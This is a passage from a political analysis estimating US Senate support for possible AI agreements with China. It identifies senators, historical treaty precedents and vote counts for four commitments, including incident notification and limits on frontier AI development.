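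A search for four votes would have to go beyond the populists. These ten Republicans will be in the Senate in January, at least at first, and have given some sign of openness on one part of the problem:

| Senator | Evidence | Next election |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Wrote a federal testing bill with Blumenthal | 2030 |
| Jerry Moran, Kansas | Cosponsored the 2024 bill to license the largest models | 2028 |
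| John Kennedy, Louisiana | Planned his own kill switch bill | 2028 |
| Ashley Moody, Florida | Asked about incident reporting at a hearing | 2028 |
| Chuck Grassley, Iowa | Introduced a 2025 bill to protect AI whistleblowers | 2028 |
| Todd Young, Indiana | Helped to lead the 2023 AI forums | 2028 |
| Mike Rounds, South Dakota | Helped to lead the 2023 AI forums | 2032 |
| James Lankford, Oklahoma | Supported talks towards "some kind of international agreement" | 2028 |
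| Lisa Murkowski, Alaska | Voted for New START | 2028 |
| Jim Banks, Indiana | Would discuss policies with China that America wants anyway | 2030 |

Most of the evidence concerns American companies rather than China. Only Lankford and Banks have spoken about an AI agreement with Beijing, and Banks rejects arms control. Democrats could reasonably hope for four votes from this list for incident warnings. For a treaty, they would need all ten and one more from outside the list.

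The list is shorter in the House, where about five Republicans have backed a power to halt frontier models. They are too few to override a Trump veto of a domestic safety law. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects the Trump administration to strongly oppose the Democrats' plans.

### Adding the China hawks

The hawks are a much larger group. Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts, Dave McCormick, Jim Risch, Tim Scott and Banks have all sponsored or backed chip measures, and several have worked closely with Democrats. If half a dozen hawks joined half a dozen of the senators in the table above, a treaty would have enough votes.

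Strict verification might not win them over, even though many of them say that China cheats. New START had inspections, and Risch and Roger Wicker still voted against it. In 2015, Cotton wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders, signed by 47 Republican senators, warning that the next president could revoke Obama's nuclear deal. Senators like these may distrust any bargain with a hostile government.

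Verification could also drive hawks away. China would expect as much access as it gave, so tougher inspections of Chinese data centres would mean tougher inspections of American ones. A senator who thinks Chinese engineers steal American designs will not want them inside an OpenAI data centre. Negotiators could reduce this problem by using sealed monitoring equipment or inspectors from neutral countries, but they would have to show that the equipment worked before anyone relied on it.

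Chip controls would be the other likely obstacle. Democrats and the hawks could fairly easily agree to keep them, but China might then refuse to sign.

For now, this coalition looks most useful for agreements that pass Banks's test, because the hawks would not see them as concessions.

### A Republican president brings his party

Until January 2029, all of these coalitions depend on Trump to negotiate an agreement. It is unclear how many Republicans would support one if he campaigned for it.

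Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz studied a version of this question in *The Ratification Premium* (2018). They drew on the history of American arms control and a survey experiment, in which different groups judge different versions of a hypothetical case. They found that hawkish presidents have an advantage because voters infer that a deal with an enemy is reasonably safe if a president known for toughness signs it. When a dovish president signs one, voters look to hawkish senators for reassurance, and those senators can demand concessions in return for their support.

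Obama's $85 billion for the weapons complex is an example of that price, or "premium". Jimmy Carter also raised defence spending and approved a new missile while seeking votes for the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union. He asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan, a hawk, won 93 votes for his 1987 missile treaty.

Under this theory, Trump could get an AI agreement through the Senate more easily than a Democrat could. He would be unusually credible if he later asked for limits on AI, because he has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and could hardly be accused of panic.

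His reputation is less useful on China. He has imposed high tariffs, but he also approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, and senators in both parties think he gives Beijing too much. The hawks might therefore demand as much from him as they would from a dove, perhaps insisting that Congress write the chip controls into law. The research may also apply poorly here because survey respondents may not react as senators would, the history mostly concerns nuclear weapons and Moscow, and party loyalty may now matter more to voters than a president's reputation for toughness.

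The best precedent from Trump's own presidency is the trade agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement. A Democratic House approved it by 385 votes to 41 in December 2019, one day after impeaching him, and the Senate later approved it by 89 to 10. House Democrats had first made him reopen the text to strengthen enforcement of labour rules. So Democrats will vote for a Trump agreement if they can change it and claim some of the credit. But Canada and Mexico, unlike China, are friendly countries, and many American companies wanted the deal.

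If Trump persuaded half of the Senate's Republicans to vote for an AI treaty, it could lose 11 Democrats and still pass. He may no longer have that much influence. Wallach told Stevenson that Trump was "at sort of his weakest point of either of his two terms", and Republican hawks have been defying him over chips. Fewer have defied him over AI safety, which is some reason to think they would follow him on that issue whichever position he took.

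This coalition is most likely to split over what else Trump puts in the package, because chip sales could lose him both hawks and Democrats.

### Testing four commitments

The table gives estimates of whether each coalition could reach 60 Senate votes for legislation to support a commitment, assuming a president had agreed to it. The estimates are based on public records, not counts of promised votes.

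| Commitment | Democrats alone | With populists | With hawks | With a Republican president leading his party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | No, about 56 | Just short | Probably | Very likely |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | No, about 56 | Just short | Very likely | Almost certain |
| Shared testing standards | No, 50 to 56 | Short | Possible | Probable |
| Verified limit on frontier development | No, perhaps 35 to 45 | No | Unlikely | Possible, but less likely than not |

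**Incident notification.** Trump and Xi have already agreed to a channel, so Congress may not need to vote. A vote would be useful if members wanted to require companies to report quickly or to let officials share those reports with Beijing. Either provision would fit naturally in the annual defence bill.

**Human control of nuclear weapons.** Only this one of the four would have a good chance of winning 67 votes as a treaty. Congress has already adopted the principle, and the United States would give up little by agreeing to it. Members would mostly argue about definitions. A ban on letting AI launch a missile is easy to support, but a rule that covered software for detecting an attack might alarm the armed forces. Some hawks would also object that nobody could check China's software, although by Banks's reasoning that would not matter much.

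**Shared testing standards.** Democrats disagree about preemption, so their total might fall below 56. Hawley, Jerry Moran and perhaps Kennedy are plausible supporters. The hawks might add a few more votes if each country tested its own models and kept the details secret, but that would also make it easier to cheat on the agreement.

The estimate that 35 to 45 Democrats would support **a verified limit on frontier development** is generous, since many of them have said nothing about one. With 40 Democrats, a statute would need 20 Republicans and a treaty 27. Support from that many Republicans is hard to imagine unless Trump backs the limit.

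A limit could survive with far fewer votes if Congress had to vote to block it rather than to approve it. Under the 2015 Iran review law, Congress could stop the nuclear deal only by passing a resolution against it, which Obama could veto. Opponents had 58 senators, but 42 Democrats kept the resolution from reaching a final vote. A similar law for AI would let an agreement survive with 41 senators willing to block a final vote, or 34 willing to uphold a veto.

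This would work only if Congress had already given the president the power to enforce the limit on American companies, which even the FRONTIER Act would not do. China would also have good reason to ask for something that lasted longer, since Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after it survived in the Senate.

### What could change the count

The next Senate will be less familiar with these questions. It will have 19 new members, the largest class in almost five decades, according to CBS News. Two more will be appointed to replace Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, who were both elected governor. Klobuchar can name her own successor after taking office in Minnesota, so Democrats should keep her seat, but they will lose their main negotiator with Thune and Cruz.

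Several of the Republicans who seemed most open to an agreement are leaving. Steve Daines and Thom Tillis are retiring, and Susan Collins of Maine, who voted for New START, lost her seat. Five of the six new Republicans come from the House, and none of them is among the five House Republicans who backed a power to halt frontier models.

The 13 new Democrats are harder to judge. Many come from states that usually vote Republican, and Schumer expects them to give the party's economic agenda a "mid-American flavor", ABC News reported. They might favor strict rules for technology companies but still fear ads accusing them of trusting Xi.

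In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. She is promoting her own bill, and the midterms were also about Trump, prices and the war in Iran. Even if voters do want domestic rules, they may not want an agreement with China.

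The 2028 election will probably matter more than any of these changes. Seven of the ten Republicans in the table above hold seats that are up that year, and two sitting senators, John Cornyn and Bill Cassidy, lost their Republican primaries in 2026. The seven could fairly safely support an agreement that Trump had signed, but they could lose their seats if they supported one that he opposed.

Timing could therefore change several votes. New START took eight months from signature to approval, so an agreement that Trump signed in early 2027 could reach a vote before the 2028 primaries began. After that, the weeks following the November election might be better than the campaign, because retiring and defeated senators would have less to lose. Obama won approval for New START in those weeks of 2010, when three of the 13 Republicans who voted for it were about to leave the Senate.

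A Democratic president would find it easier to keep Democrats united but would have to offer Republicans more for their votes, most likely chip controls and military spending on AI. A Republican successor might inherit Trump's agreement and want to keep it, or might have won the nomination by attacking it. Candidates will also respond to public opinion. Transformer, which published Trahan's article, has also published a poll headlined "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". If polls still show this through the primaries, Republicans who have avoided the subject will have to decide whether their voters would accept a slowdown that includes China.
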